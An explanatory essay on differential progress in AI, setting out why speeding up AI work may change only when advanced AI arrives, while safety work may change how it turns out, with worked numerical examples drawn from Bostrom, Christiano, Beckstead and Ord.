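# Differential progress versus faster AI timelines: when AI work changes the long-run future and when it changes only the date

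## What is the difference between bringing AI sooner and changing how it turns out?

Work on artificial intelligence (AI) can affect when advanced AI arrives, what kind of future follows, or both. Philosophers and AI researchers have discussed the difference between these effects since the early 2000s, mostly under the name *differential progress*. The term means advancing developments that reduce risk relative to developments that increase it, either by speeding up the first kind or by slowing the second.

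A hypothetical company expects to finish a powerful new AI system in January 2029. In one scenario, engineers find a more efficient way to train it, so the same system is ready six months earlier, in July 2028. In another, the release date stays the same, but researchers build a safety test that reliably shows whether the system will keep behaving well outside the laboratory. They finish the test in December 2028, a month before release. If the system has a dangerous fault, the company finds out while it can still retrain the system or hold it back.

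The engineers have changed when the system arrives, and the researchers may also have changed what happens afterward, but only if three conditions hold. First, the system must have a fault that the test can detect. Second, the company must act on a bad result, which it may not want to do a month before launch. Third, the test must be one that nobody else would have matched in time. This last condition concerns the *counterfactual effect* of the work, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If three other laboratories were about to publish an equally good test, the researchers' work changes very little.

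### Some vocabulary

The research group Forethought, in *Broad Timelines*, defines *AI timelines* as how long it will be before AI has truly transformative effects on the world. A timeline in this sense is a forecast. Forecasters often give it as a median, the year by which they think such AI is as likely as not to have arrived. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018 and 2029 by August 2021. Kokotajlo revised his estimate without making AI arrive four decades sooner. So "shorter timelines" can mean a revised forecast, or it can mean *timeline acceleration*, in which someone makes advanced AI arrive earlier than it otherwise would.

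*Capabilities* are what AI systems can do, whether or not they do what people want. *Alignment* is the work of getting a system to pursue what its developers and users intend. *Safety work* includes alignment and anything else that makes AI less dangerous, such as testing systems before release or preventing criminals from using them. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) has caused a good deal of argument about where safety work ends. In RLHF, people pick which of a language model's answers they prefer, a scoring model learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that score highly.

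Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave the usual definition of the worst outcomes, *existential catastrophes*, which either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. These would include extinction and survival under conditions that nobody could ever improve.

The *expected value* of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company's system has a 10 per cent chance of causing existential catastrophe and that the safety test lowers this to 9 per cent. If a future after catastrophe is worth nothing and a future without one is worth V, the expected value of the future rises from 0.90V to 0.91V. The gain is a hundredth of V, and V may be enormous because it includes the value of everything humanity and its successors might do.

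### Bostrom's proposal, and the complaint that it is futile

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the original idea in a few paragraphs near the end of the 2002 paper. The EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *Differential progress* presents it as an alternative to the view that existential risk is a reason to slow down technology as a whole. New technology lowers some risks and raises others. Also, a humanity that never developed advanced technology would, by Bostrom's definition, have lost its potential.

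Bans on particular technologies are hard to enforce. Bostrom thought it probably impossible to prevent the development of any feasible technology with large commercial potential. A ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but not for a self-replicating machine that can survive in the wild, where a single breach could kill everyone. People can still influence how fast different technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. Bostrom used the term *differential technological development* for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. In biotechnology, this means getting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors early and biological weapons as late as possible. He regarded developments that help attack and defence equally as neutral for security, unless they came from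 countries "we identify as responsible", a description that readers in other countries might dispute.

In the paper, Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence, a machine far cleverer than any human and with the wrong goals, among the ways humanity could go extinct. But he also listed superintelligence among the technologies most worth speeding up. He reasoned that humanity will have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, whatever it does, while an early superintelligence could help with other dangers. For instance, it could shorten the period between the first dangerous nanomachines and adequate defences against them. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer if it came first. This argument is entirely about the order in which technologies arrive, and it favours faster AI. It assumes that the dangers of superintelligence are about as large early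 as late, an assumption Bostrom did not defend in the passage.

Even if somebody will build any feasible technology eventually, a funder who holds back can still make a difference, because funding decisions can affect when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context. Bostrom made this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in passages collected in a 2020 summary, *Differential technological development*. He was willing to assume a strong version of the premise, the *technological completion conjecture*, which holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could give them. For example, if a vaccine arrives ten years before an engineered virus instead of ten years after it, the world ends up with the same inventions but far fewer deaths.

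Bostrom also noticed that researchers hardly ever use the futility complaint against their own funding, by turning down a grant because foreign laboratories would do the work anyway. He suspected self-serving bias, but allowed for a more charitable explanation. If a technology brings its inventors a small benefit and imposes a larger harm on everybody, and the harm will come regardless, even a largely altruistic inventor might as well collect the benefit. The reply to the futility complaint shows that the order in which technologies arrive matters, but it doesn't settle the harder question of whether a particular funder or researcher has enough influence to change that order.

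### From technologies to ideas

Bostrom was comparing whole technologies with one another. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who both worked on the risks of superhuman AI, applied the comparison within AI research. They argued that a good outcome would depend partly on solving certain problems in decision theory and value theory before anyone built the first superhuman AI. A solution to a problem in value theory is not a technology in the ordinary sense, so they recommended *differential intellectual progress*, which prioritizes intellectual progress that reduces risk over intellectual progress that increases it and includes Bostrom's idea as a special case. In a passage quoted in a 2020 guide to these terms by the research group Convergence Analysis, they said that AI safety should progress faster than AI capabilities, so that the first superhuman AI would be safe. They introduced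 this pairing of safety with capabilities, which was not in Bostrom's proposal.

The idea later widened. Brian Tomasik tentatively suggested that people advance social science and cosmopolitan attitudes relative to technology in general. Convergence Analysis then proposed shortening "differential intellectual progress" to "differential progress", where "progress" means any fairly lasting change, good or bad. This would include the spread of democracy to another country, which might reduce risk but is mostly a matter of politics and requires no new invention. The guide offers this as an illustration and doesn't claim that it would reduce risk. According to EA Forum, Bostrom later broadened "technology" to include institutional designs, ideologies and memes, so his term now means nearly the same thing as "differential progress".

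However, differential progress is not the same as doing good. Handing out malaria bednets may be excellent because it saves infants, regardless of its effect on the risks facing humanity. Delaying a technology that is hugely useful and only very slightly risky would count as differential progress but could still be a mistake.

Governments have since begun to use this language. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Singapore convened an international meeting in May 2026 to drive investment in safety research "so that it keeps pace with capabilities advancement". This is a more modest aim than that of Muehlhauser and Salamon, who wanted safety research to outpace capabilities.

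### Beckstead's light bulb

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that each year of delay in reaching very advanced technology means an extremely large number of good lives are never lived. He nevertheless concluded that utilitarians should maximise the safety of technological development rather than its speed.

Beckstead (2013), in the philosophy dissertation *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, turned this contrast into a classification of three ways an action can do good. Beckstead represents the world's development trajectory as a collection of graphs, each showing how something that matters on a large scale changes over time, such as wealth, available technology, happiness, or how well things are going overall. *Proximate benefits* are short-run and fairly predictable, as when a doctor cures a child's blindness. *Speeding up development* moves the world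 along its existing trajectory more quickly, as when the cured child becomes a more productive worker and the economy reaches each stage very slightly sooner. *Trajectory changes* alter the path. Preventing an existential catastrophe would be an extreme case, and the loss of a well-loved species of dolphin would be a much smaller one.

Beckstead's example of speeding up is the light bulb. If Thomas Edison hadn't invented it, someone else would have done so later, so the main effect of his work was that people had electric light sooner. By contrast, the particular group of men who wrote the United States Constitution could easily have written something else, and once it was in force it became hard to alter. Social scientists call this path dependence, and their standard example is the arrangement of letters on a keyboard.

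*Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (Muehlhauser, 2013) summarizes an argument that shows why the classification matters. Humanity might last for billions of years, and how much good comes of that depends on its trajectory, so actions that change the trajectory in particular ways can have vastly more expected value than actions with only near-term benefits. Beckstead thought that making the future even one millionth better, in expectation, was worth caring about. He also called the supporting arguments highly speculative and did not claim great confidence in the thesis.

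*Past and future trajectory changes*, a later forum post, uses "trajectory change" more narrowly, for improvements to the long-term future other than preventing existential catastrophe. Beckstead's wider sense is more useful for AI, because so much of the work aims to prevent a catastrophe. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord replaces the collection of graphs with a single curve showing the value of humanity's condition at each moment. He treats the area under it as the value of the whole future.

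The safety test from the two projects is a candidate for a trajectory change because it arrives before the release of a system that could do irreversible harm. As with the light bulb, somebody would presumably have built such a test sooner or later, but a year after the release it might be useless. This example connects Beckstead's distinction with Bostrom's, since speeding up one development changes the path when it puts that development ahead of another that nobody can undo.

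### Two divisions that do not line up

Date versus direction classifies AI work by its consequences, while capabilities versus safety classifies it by subject matter, based on what the researchers are trying to achieve. Because these are separate distinctions, it doesn't follow that capabilities work moves the date while safety work improves the direction.

Bostrom's 2002 case for early superintelligence recommends a capability because of its effect on which dangers humanity survives, so it is, at least in form, a counterexample to the idea that capability work changes only the date. Safety work can also move the date. A company will struggle to sell a model that ignores instructions or abuses its customers, and a technique that fixes these faults may bring the release forward. RLHF is the standard example. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human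 Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), describes using this one method to train for both helpfulness, which is much of what customers pay for, and harmlessness, which safety researchers want.

The two imaginary projects also interfere with each other if the same company runs both. The engineers finish the system in July 2028 and the researchers finish the test in December, so a company that releases as soon as it can will put the system in public use five months before anyone can test it properly. According to the EA Forum's entry on speeding up development, faster development could make trajectory changes more or less likely, and this effect could outweigh all its others. If the test and the rest of the world's progress had also come six months early, the result would be a *uniform advance*, in which the same events happen in the same order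 on earlier dates. This is the case in which the long-run future is supposed to stay almost exactly as it was.

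## Why would an average piece of AI work leave the long-run future almost unchanged?

The case that ordinary AI work produces a nearly uniform advance rests on an argument about progress in general. In his 2013 blog post *How useful is “Progress”?*, Paul Christiano, who later became a prominent AI alignment researcher, argued that speeding up progress changes how soon humanity gets somewhere without changing where it is going. He published a longer version in October 2014, which the EA Forum lists as a case for the great importance of differential progress. Much of its reasoning concerns why progress across the board should matter so little.

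### Christiano's argument

Christiano was responding to an argument from history. For centuries, technological, economic and social progress has made lives better and societies more capable of dealing with trouble, so it seems that more progress should also improve the distant future. He agreed that progress has had these benefits, and that more of it would be good by the standards of anyone who cares only about the next hundred years, or perhaps even the next five hundred. He also said he found it unpleasant to argue against progress.

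He rejected the extrapolation. If two things have gone together in the past, it is reasonable to expect them to go together again, unless we know why they did and can see that the reason will stop applying. Here the reason is fairly obvious. Better technology in one year makes life better that year and makes still better technology easier to develop the next. This explains the whole historical pattern, so the pattern is not further evidence that progress now will benefit people living a million years from now.

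The next step in the argument is that growth must eventually end. Christiano relied here on a calculation in the economist Robin Hanson's *Limits To Growth*. The world economy doubles roughly every fifteen years, and at that rate it would grow by a factor of about 10²⁰⁰ in ten thousand years. The galaxy contains about 10⁷⁰ atoms, and the speed of light prevents anyone from collecting many more than that in that time. Starting from today's ten billion people, each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at the present average standard of living.

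Hanson was arguing with someone who thought virtual reality offered a way around physical limits on growth, because economies produce value, not matter, and everybody could preside over a simulated utopia. He asked what it would mean for a single life to be 10¹⁴⁰ times better off than bare subsistence. Suppose a person living at subsistence values income by its square root, a common way of representing aversion to risk. This person can either have today's average standard of living, about twenty times higher, for certain, or roll 69 ten-sided dice and get the 10¹⁴⁰-times-better life only if they all come up 1. Under the square-root rule, the person should choose the dice. Hanson thought no experience could be worth that much to a human, although he allowed that one might design creatures with such tastes.

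Christiano's argument depends only on growth leveling off long before humanity has to come to an end, whenever that happens. A year's head start would benefit someone born shortly before the plateau but not someone born a hundred thousand years into it, when conditions would be the same either way. The argument would fail if progress were going to stop on a fixed date, say in 2100, and whatever level people had reached by then became permanent. Christiano found that implausible because the things that could stop progress mostly depend on what people do and what technology they have, so faster progress would bring them sooner too.

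The plateau argument works only if humanity reaches the plateau. Something might go permanently wrong first, and a more advanced society might be better at preventing it. Christiano answered that people create almost all of the problems that could permanently change human affairs, usually with new technology. In 2014 he thought that humanity could barely ruin its own future yet, except possibly through climate change or a particularly bad nuclear war, and that nearly all the risk would come from things nobody had built. Faster progress improves people's ability to cope with these problems, but it brings the problems forward at almost the same rate.

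A subtler possibility is that a society making fast progress functions better, and so deals better with each problem when it comes. Christiano considered this interesting but speculative. He distinguished being rich from getting rich quickly. A society with a given level of technology has roughly the same wealth however long it took to get there, so only the effects of speed itself would count.

If all this is right, faster progress makes the same events happen earlier. Christiano imagined magically replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. People would have a lot more fun over the following century, but in the long run the same things would happen a hundred years sooner. The first nuclear weapons would explode in 1845, and governments would be no better or worse prepared for them than they were in 1945.

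He concluded that faster AI progress would hugely benefit the present generation, but that improving people's understanding of where AI was going was probably more important, since it could lower the chance of AI developing badly. He expected such understanding to affect the world much less than work that advances AI. He did not regard this as an objection, because a small effect on how AI turns out can matter more than a large effect on when it arrives.

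### Dangers that keep to the calendar

Faster technological progress does not make an asteroid hit sooner. A commenter on the 2014 version raised this objection, and added supervolcanoes and contact with intelligent aliens. If such an event is going to happen in a particular year, the technology available that year may determine whether anybody survives, so all the progress made beforehand helps. These events are very rare, but given enough time one is bound to happen.

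Dangers such as asteroid impacts are *calendar-driven*, because their timing doesn't depend on what people have invented. Engineered diseases are *progress-driven*, because they become possible when technology reaches a certain point. With faster progress, humanity is better equipped when an asteroid arrives, but it faces engineered diseases earlier and with the same equipment as before.

Christiano replied that he estimated the combined risk from aliens and natural disasters at less than 0.01 per cent a year. The commenter didn't think this was small. If progress continues for another thousand years, the risk adds up to nearly 10 per cent.

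The length of our exposure to natural danger makes almost no difference to the value of speeding up progress. Suppose the danger is *r* each year until technology removes it after *T* years. The chance of surviving is then (1 − *r*)ᵀ. If the whole world gets one year ahead, the danger lasts *T* − 1 years, and the chance of surviving rises by *r*(1 − *r*)ᵀ⁻¹, which can never be more than *r*, the danger in a single year. With *r* at 0.01 per cent and *T* at a thousand years, the total danger is about 9.5 per cent, and ending it one year sooner raises the chance of surviving by about 0.009 percentage points.

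Other estimates of natural danger are much lower than Christiano's upper limit. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* puts the chance of a ten-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth at about one in a hundred million per year, and treats this as the largest natural extinction risk that anyone can estimate reasonably well. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* concludes that the rate of extinction from outside causes is tiny even on geological timescales.

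Human-made dangers look larger than natural ones. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses tournament forecasts to estimate the yearly risk of extinction from engineered pandemics, once technology makes such pandemics possible. The estimate is 0.00016 per cent a year based on forecasts by superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, and 0.02286 per cent based on forecasts by specialists in the subject. These estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred, so neither deserves much confidence. But even the lower one is 160 times the asteroid figure, and the higher one is more than twice Christiano's ceiling for all natural dangers combined.

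Christiano also thought that anyone worried about natural disasters had better options than general progress. By his estimate, reducing the danger from them by 1 per cent over the next year does about as much good as making all human progress 1 per cent faster over the same year, and the world spends far less on the first than on the second. The commenter remained pessimistic about targeted work because people have sped up progress before, but he wasn't sure that additional efforts to change its direction had ever succeeded. That is a reasonable worry about whether changing direction works, but it doesn't make faster progress more valuable.

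### Wars, lifetimes and movements

Many ordinary things also happen at a pace that is at least partly independent of progress. In *The value of prosperity*, Christiano (2013) considered what would happen if everybody's real income rose by 1 per cent. The main effect would be to speed up whatever people are paying for. Some bad events are by-products of productive activity and would speed up too, but others, such as wars, industrial accidents and natural disasters, are not purely by-products. The value of prosperity therefore depends on which processes it speeds up.

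He defended a more optimistic version of this in an argument with the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. If growth speeds up technology more than it speeds up wars, fewer wars will happen before any given technological milestone. People also don't age faster in a more productive economy, so they get more education over a lifetime. Katja Grace made a related point in *Economic growth and parallelization of work*. If the economy grows and the population doesn't, each AI researcher gets more done before someone who doesn't yet know the work has to take over. Grace concluded that growth is more like letting people do things faster than like speeding up time.

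*Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (Yudkowsky, 2013) suggested that slower growth would give people more time to work out how to build friendly AI (FAI), meaning superhuman AI whose goals are good for humanity. Yudkowsky's question was whether humanity would be better placed if it had reached the technology of 2013 in 2003, not whether the world would be wiser if it were poorer.

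In the comments, Wei Dai illustrated the worry with invented numbers. In the example, unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000, and the world does 10 units a year on the first and 1 on the second. With no economic growth, unfriendly AI is 100 years away. If growth increases both kinds of work by 5 per cent a year, it is about 35 years away, which leaves much less time for something to change the situation.

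The example is useful because the two kinds of AI work advance in step. In either case, friendly AI has received 100 of its 2,000 units when somebody finishes the unfriendly kind. Within AI research, growth only makes the same failure happen sooner. Dai's objection depends entirely on events outside the research that might prevent the failure but don't speed up enough to make up for the lost time.

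Yudkowsky's candidate for such an event was the growth of the movement of people who care about these problems. The movement was growing faster than the economy, so extra calendar time would make it larger relative to everything else. Another commenter called this the strongest single argument that growth might be bad, but said that it depends on how much the movement's growth responds to the economy's. Faster economic growth would make the movement relatively smaller if the movement grows at its own pace, but would change nothing if the movement speeds up in proportion. The commenter guessed that the response was somewhere in between and did not know how anyone could measure it.

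Calendar-driven dangers therefore make faster progress somewhat better than neutral, while calendar-driven help makes it somewhat worse. Neither side of this exchange had the measurements to tell which effect is larger. Christiano's calculations do show that natural catastrophe, the best-understood item on the list, is small.

Christiano's side of the discussion relies on a method from his *Taxonomy of change* (2013). He treated everything that happens in a year as neutral when taken together, since it amounts to the world being one year further on. He then judged each kind of change against that total, including disasters, the use of natural resources, political change, technology, infrastructure and philosophical progress. If disasters and resource depletion make the future worse, the other changes must, on balance, make it better by the same amount. The same method works within a single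 field.

### A worked example in minutes and hours

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI field produces 100 units of capabilities progress and 5 units of safety progress every year. A unit of either takes the same effort, and researchers can choose which to work on. A small project can produce 0.0105 units, one ten-thousandth of the year's total.

If the project follows the existing mix of work, it produces 0.01 units of capabilities and 0.0005 units of safety. Each is one ten-thousandth of what the field produces in a year, so the project advances both by 0.0001 years, or about 53 minutes. Every later development in the field happens about 53 minutes earlier, in the same order.

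If the project works only on safety, it produces 0.0105 units of safety work, while the field produces 5 a year. This moves safety forward by 0.0021 years, or about 18 hours, and leaves capabilities unchanged. If the project works only on capabilities, it moves them forward by about 55 minutes and leaves safety unchanged. The same effort moves safety forward about twenty times as far because the field does about one twentieth as much safety work as capabilities work.

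| What the project does | Capabilities move forward | Safety moves forward | Lead gained by safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing mix | 53 minutes | 53 minutes | none |
| Only safety | none | 18 hours | 18 hours |
| Only capabilities | 55 minutes | none | minus 55 minutes |

A project that produces *s* units of safety and *c* units of capabilities gives safety a lead of *s*/5 − *c*/100 years. Adding this up for every project in the year gives 5/5 − 100/100, which is zero. The total is zero by definition, because a year of progress is defined as the year's total output, so it would be the same however reckless or cautious the field is.

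This simplified example assumes that contributions to progress add together, that nobody else would have done the project's work, and that a discovery made an hour early makes everything after it happen an hour early too. It does not show how far real projects move the date.

### Average, typical and marginal work

Most AI work can shift the balance between safety and capabilities even if the average effect is zero. Suppose that the field in the example consists of 10,000 projects of equal size, and that each works entirely on one or the other. About 9,524 of them work on capabilities, and each shortens safety's lead by 55 minutes. The other 476 work on safety, and each lengthens the lead by 18 hours. The losses and gains each total one year, so they cancel out.

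The average project in this field has no effect on the lead, but every actual project has some. Somebody who took a job at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of making things slightly worse and a 5 per cent chance of making them much better. Real projects usually contribute to both capabilities and safety, which would narrow the spread of effects without changing the average. The typical project still makes things slightly worse, as long as most projects lean slightly towards capabilities and a few lean heavily towards safety.

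Marginal work, the work that happens only because somebody adds another researcher or grant, can differ from average work because new money need not follow the existing mix. Suppose an investor funds one more project of the same size to build a commercial product, and it produces a hundred units of capabilities for every unit of safety, instead of twenty. It moves capabilities forward by about 55 minutes and safety by about 11, so safety loses about 44 minutes relative to capabilities. A charity's next grant might lean just as far toward safety. The marginal effect is what matters when someone is deciding whether to take a job or fund a project. The average is at most a first guess at that effect for someone who knows nothing else about the work.

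A zero average also doesn't show whether the field is heading somewhere good. Suppose, in the same example, that someone will build a dangerous system once the field has produced 1,000 units of capabilities, and that making the system safe takes 100 units of safety. At the existing rates, the system arrives after ten years, when the field has produced only 50 units of safety. An average project leaves the shortfall at 50 and brings the system 53 minutes closer. If the field had produced 10 units of safety a year, it would have had all 100 in time, and the average project would still have had no effect on the lead.

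Holden Karnofsky's essay *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny* compares the world to a ship, on which rowing means moving faster along the current course. The value of rowing harder, or of doing anything else on board, depends on where the ship is going and who decides, which Karnofsky thinks is unclear. People who agree that average AI work is rowing can therefore still disagree about whether to welcome it. Those who expect a good destination may be glad to arrive sooner, while those who expect a bad one will want to steer, or at least to stop rowing until someone else does.

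### From all progress to AI progress

Christiano's thought experiment replaced the whole world of 1800 with the whole world of 1900, including its parliaments, hospitals, schools and treaties as well as its factories. AI researchers, by contrast, move AI forward while most of the rest of the world stays where it was. Christiano said in 2014 that he was not making an argument about AI or any other particular scenario, and applying his argument to AI requires a further premise.

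The premise matters once the worked example includes a third kind of progress, the world's preparations outside AI research (laws, inspectors, disease surveillance, vaccine factories and agreements between governments). An average AI project moves capabilities and AI safety forward by 53 minutes each and does nothing for these preparations. Safety keeps pace with capabilities, but both gain 53 minutes on the preparations. Over all 10,000 projects, the gain comes to a year. The preparations normally keep pace because the rest of the world advances them by a year in that time, without any contribution from the AI researchers.

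So the result depends on whether we compare average AI work with other AI research or with all human work. It has no differential effect within AI research, by definition, but in the world as a whole it advances AI relative to everything else. Average work in any field favours that field, but this matters for AI because civilization depends on whether legislatures can keep up with it.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) call the problem "asymmetric acceleration". According to the paper's abstract, AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, and hard-to-reverse decisions would come in rapid succession. Its examples include new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, and digital beings with moral claims. AI safety research may help with all of these, but people outside the laboratory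 also have to decide who may own the weapons and what rights the digital beings have.

The interview *Will MacAskill on AI causing a "century in a decade"* (Wiblin, 2025) discusses why this would be so difficult. Human institutions and decision-making adapt much more slowly than the technology would advance. If, for illustration, a century of progress happened in five years, a parliament elected for four would have to deal with eighty years' worth of new technology in a single term. Its members might have excellent AI advisers, but they would still have to hold hearings and persuade one another, and voters would get one chance to replace them.

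AI progress also speeds up some of the world's other preparations. Officials can use AI to draft rules, and biologists can use it to design vaccines. Suppose that each year of AI progress brings these preparations forward by *k* years. The average project then advances AI by (1 − *k*) × 53 minutes relative to them. That is the full 53 minutes if *k* is zero and 37 minutes if *k* is 0.3. If *k* is 1, everything advances equally, as in Christiano's uniform advance. But *k* varies between kinds of preparation. It might be greater than 1 for the early stages of vaccine design, where computers can do much of the work, while ratifying a treaty hardly speeds up at all.

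In 2013, Christiano asked which processes prosperity speeds up and which it leaves behind. Applying that question consistently to AI counts against treating average AI work as neutral, but whether the work is helpful or harmful depends on what AI gets ahead of. If AI gets ahead of biosecurity, criminals may get help with a pathogen before hospitals can detect it. If it gets ahead of some other dangerous technology, it may provide the defences in time, which was Bostrom's reason for wanting superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology.

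### What "near zero" requires

A project's effect on the long-run future can be near zero because the project is small or because its good and bad effects cancel. The figure of 53 minutes is small because the example divides a year's work into 10,000 pieces. But a field can do a great deal of harm even if each member does a negligible amount. The claim worth testing is therefore that average AI work has almost no long-run effect *for its size*, because its good and bad effects nearly cancel.

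A piece of AI work leaves the long-run future almost unchanged only if it advances safety and capabilities in about the same proportions as the field would have anyway, including through what it leads other people to do. A project whose own results are an ordinary mix of the two doesn't meet this condition if its success attracts a billion dollars to capabilities research.

A further condition, and the one most likely to fail, is that either preparations outside AI research have little influence on how advanced AI turns out, or AI progress speeds them up almost as much as it speeds up advanced AI. Someone who thinks everything depends on whether the builders solve a technical problem before they switch the system on can accept the first alternative, because legislatures would then hardly matter. Someone who worries about engineered pandemics or seizures of power can't accept it and has to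 rely on the second, which is hard to believe of institutions whose pace is set by elections and court dates.

The remaining conditions are less specific to AI. Dangers and help that depend on the calendar date must be small or roughly offset each other. The risk must depend on the order of events, not on how quickly they follow one another. The time gained must be worth little compared with a change in direction.

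If preparation outside AI matters and lags behind, an average project's effect on the long-run future is no longer zero, but the case for choosing work carefully gets stronger. In the example, a safety project still moves safety forward 18 hours relative to capabilities, without bringing forward anything that legislatures have to deal with. Work on outside preparation becomes a competing option. If the world makes only 5 units of relevant progress a year on disease surveillance and AI law, a project of the same size could move them forward by 18 hours too, without employing any AI researchers.

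## What is an earlier arrival worth in itself?

The argument that average AI work leaves the long-run future almost unchanged relies on the assumption that gaining a little time is worth little. We can test this by asking how much better or worse the future would be if advanced AI and everything after it arrived one year sooner, with the same chance of catastrophe.

We can calculate what an earlier arrival is worth using the curve with which the philosopher Toby Ord measures the value of humanity's future. The curve's height at time *t* is *v*(*t*), in units of value per year. To a classical utilitarian, this would be all the happiness in the world at that moment minus all the suffering, though it could also include knowledge, art or equality. The value of the future is the area under the curve from the present, time 0, to the end of humanity, time *T*. If *v* averages 10 units a year for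 a million years, the future is worth 10 million units.

The method works only if it makes sense to add up value and assign each part of it to a date. It therefore doesn't apply to a theory that judges outcomes by the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live. The method also leaves out any part of morality that isn't about value, such as rules that nobody may break.

### Sliding the curve one year to the left

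In a uniform advance of one year, humanity skips the coming year and goes straight to the conditions of the year after. Let A be the value of the skipped year, B the value of everything after it until the original end date, and C the value that one more year beyond that date would have had. Without the advance, humanity gets A + B.

With the advance, the result depends on what brings humanity to an end. If the sun burns out on a fixed date, humanity gets through B a year early and has time for C as well. The total is B + C, so the change is C − A. Each of these is a strip one year wide. C is roughly *v*(*T*) high and A is roughly *v*(0) high, which gives

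gain ≈ (*v*(*T*) − *v*(0)) × 1 year.

If the end comes a year earlier along with everything else, humanity gets B alone, and

loss ≈ *v*(0) × 1 year.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the value per year, *v*, is 1 today and quickly rises to a plateau of 10, which lasts until the end a million years from now. Reaching the plateau a year early adds 9 units if the end date is fixed, but subtracts 1 unit if the end also comes a year earlier. The whole future is worth about 10 million units.

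On a rising curve, arriving a year earlier gives people in every later year better conditions, but only those that people would have had a year later anyway. When we add up all the years, everything in between cancels, leaving only the year skipped at the start and the year added at the end. The total gain may therefore seem small for a change that improves every later year, and it doesn't grow with the length of humanity's future, except that conditions may rise higher in a longer one.

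In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord considers the case where faster progress also brings humanity's end forward. He compares it to skipping a good early track on an album whose songs keep getting better. The listener reaches the great songs sooner but hears one fewer song overall. The end date stays fixed if the final danger comes at a set time, like the death of the sun, but moves if progress drives the danger, as with nuclear war or, in Ord's view, resources that run out too soon or a slow build-up of bureaucracy or decadence.

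Ord doesn't guess which kind of ending is more likely, and he says he is not arguing against progress. But like Christiano, he doesn't think the past benefits of progress settle the question, because they don't show whether progress also brings the end closer. Economic models usually assume that progress continues forever, which hides the problem because there is no last year to lose. Ord finds this uncomfortably like a Ponzi scheme, in which each year's people receive benefits that belonged to the next year's and nobody is ever left short.

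If AI itself causes extinction, then AI arriving a year earlier also brings extinction a year earlier. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of this, and that otherwise humanity lasts until a fixed date. With the numbers above, a year's advance is worth 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 1 = 8 units, which is still a gain but less than a millionth of the future's total value.

### Speed-ups, gains and enhancements

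Ord calls sliding the curve this way an *advancement* and compares it with three other idealised changes. A *speed-up* makes everything happen faster from now on, so that humanity does in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 what would have taken 1,010. A *gain* adds a fixed amount of value to every future year, as saving a species might. An *enhancement* raises the value of every future year by the same proportion. In the table, *a* is the average height of the curve.

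| Change | Effect on the curve | Value added if the end date is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement of *d* years | Slides it left | (*v*(*T*) − *v*(0)) × *d* |
| Speed-up by a factor *g* | Squeezes it sideways | (*v*(*T*) − *a*) × (1 − 1/*g*) × *T* |
| Gain of *h* units a year | Lifts it | *h* × *T* |
| Enhancement by a factor *m* | Stretches it upward | (*m* − 1) × *a* × *T* |

Only the advancement has no *T* in its formula, so it loses ground to the others as the future gets longer. A speed-up looks far more attractive, and advanced AI seems a natural candidate, since it might permanently raise the pace of discovery. (If the end moves too, however, a speed-up just means spending less time at every level, which is a loss as long as life is good on average.)

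But a speed-up that somebody else would have caused a few years later is only an advancement, because humanity would have reached the faster pace anyway. Ord thinks this was probably true of agriculture, which people invented independently in at least five parts of the world. It seems even more likely for AI, since several companies are building similar systems months apart.

The same test disqualifies many apparent gains and enhancements. Most scientific discoveries fail it for the same reason Edison's light bulb does. Better moral values could pass if they were in place just before some event permanently fixed humanity's values. Preventing extinction passes easily, because nobody can undo an extinction later.

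### A year against a percentage point

Lowering the risk of extinction multiplies the whole expected value of the future. In Ord's example, raising the chance of survival from 80 to 81 per cent makes the future 1.25 per cent more valuable in expectation. If the future is a long plateau of high value lasting *T* years, reaching it a year early adds about one year's value, or 1/*T* of the total. Arriving a year early is therefore worth about as much as a relative increase of 1/*T* in the chance of survival.

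If humanity lasts a million years, about as long as a typical species, a year's advance is worth the same as a one-in-a-million improvement in its chance of survival. Ord thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve, because moving all of civilization forward by a year might take about a year's work by everyone alive.

The imaginary company's safety test raised the chance of survival from 90 to 91 per cent, a proportional improvement of about 1.1 per cent. If the plateau lasts a million years, that improvement is worth as much as reaching it 11,000 years sooner. The engineers' six-month head start would be worth as much as the safety test only if humanity's whole future were about 45 years long.

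Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* begins with figures that seem to favour speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them prevents more than 10 trillion lives. If people could live as computer simulations, the figure rises to about 10²⁹. By this reckoning, hardly any good deed does as much good as bringing technology forward by one second.

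Improving the odds of survival still matters much more than arriving earlier, because galaxies last for billions of years and nobody is likely to delay technology by more than decades. Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years, since 1 percent of a billion years is 10 million years.

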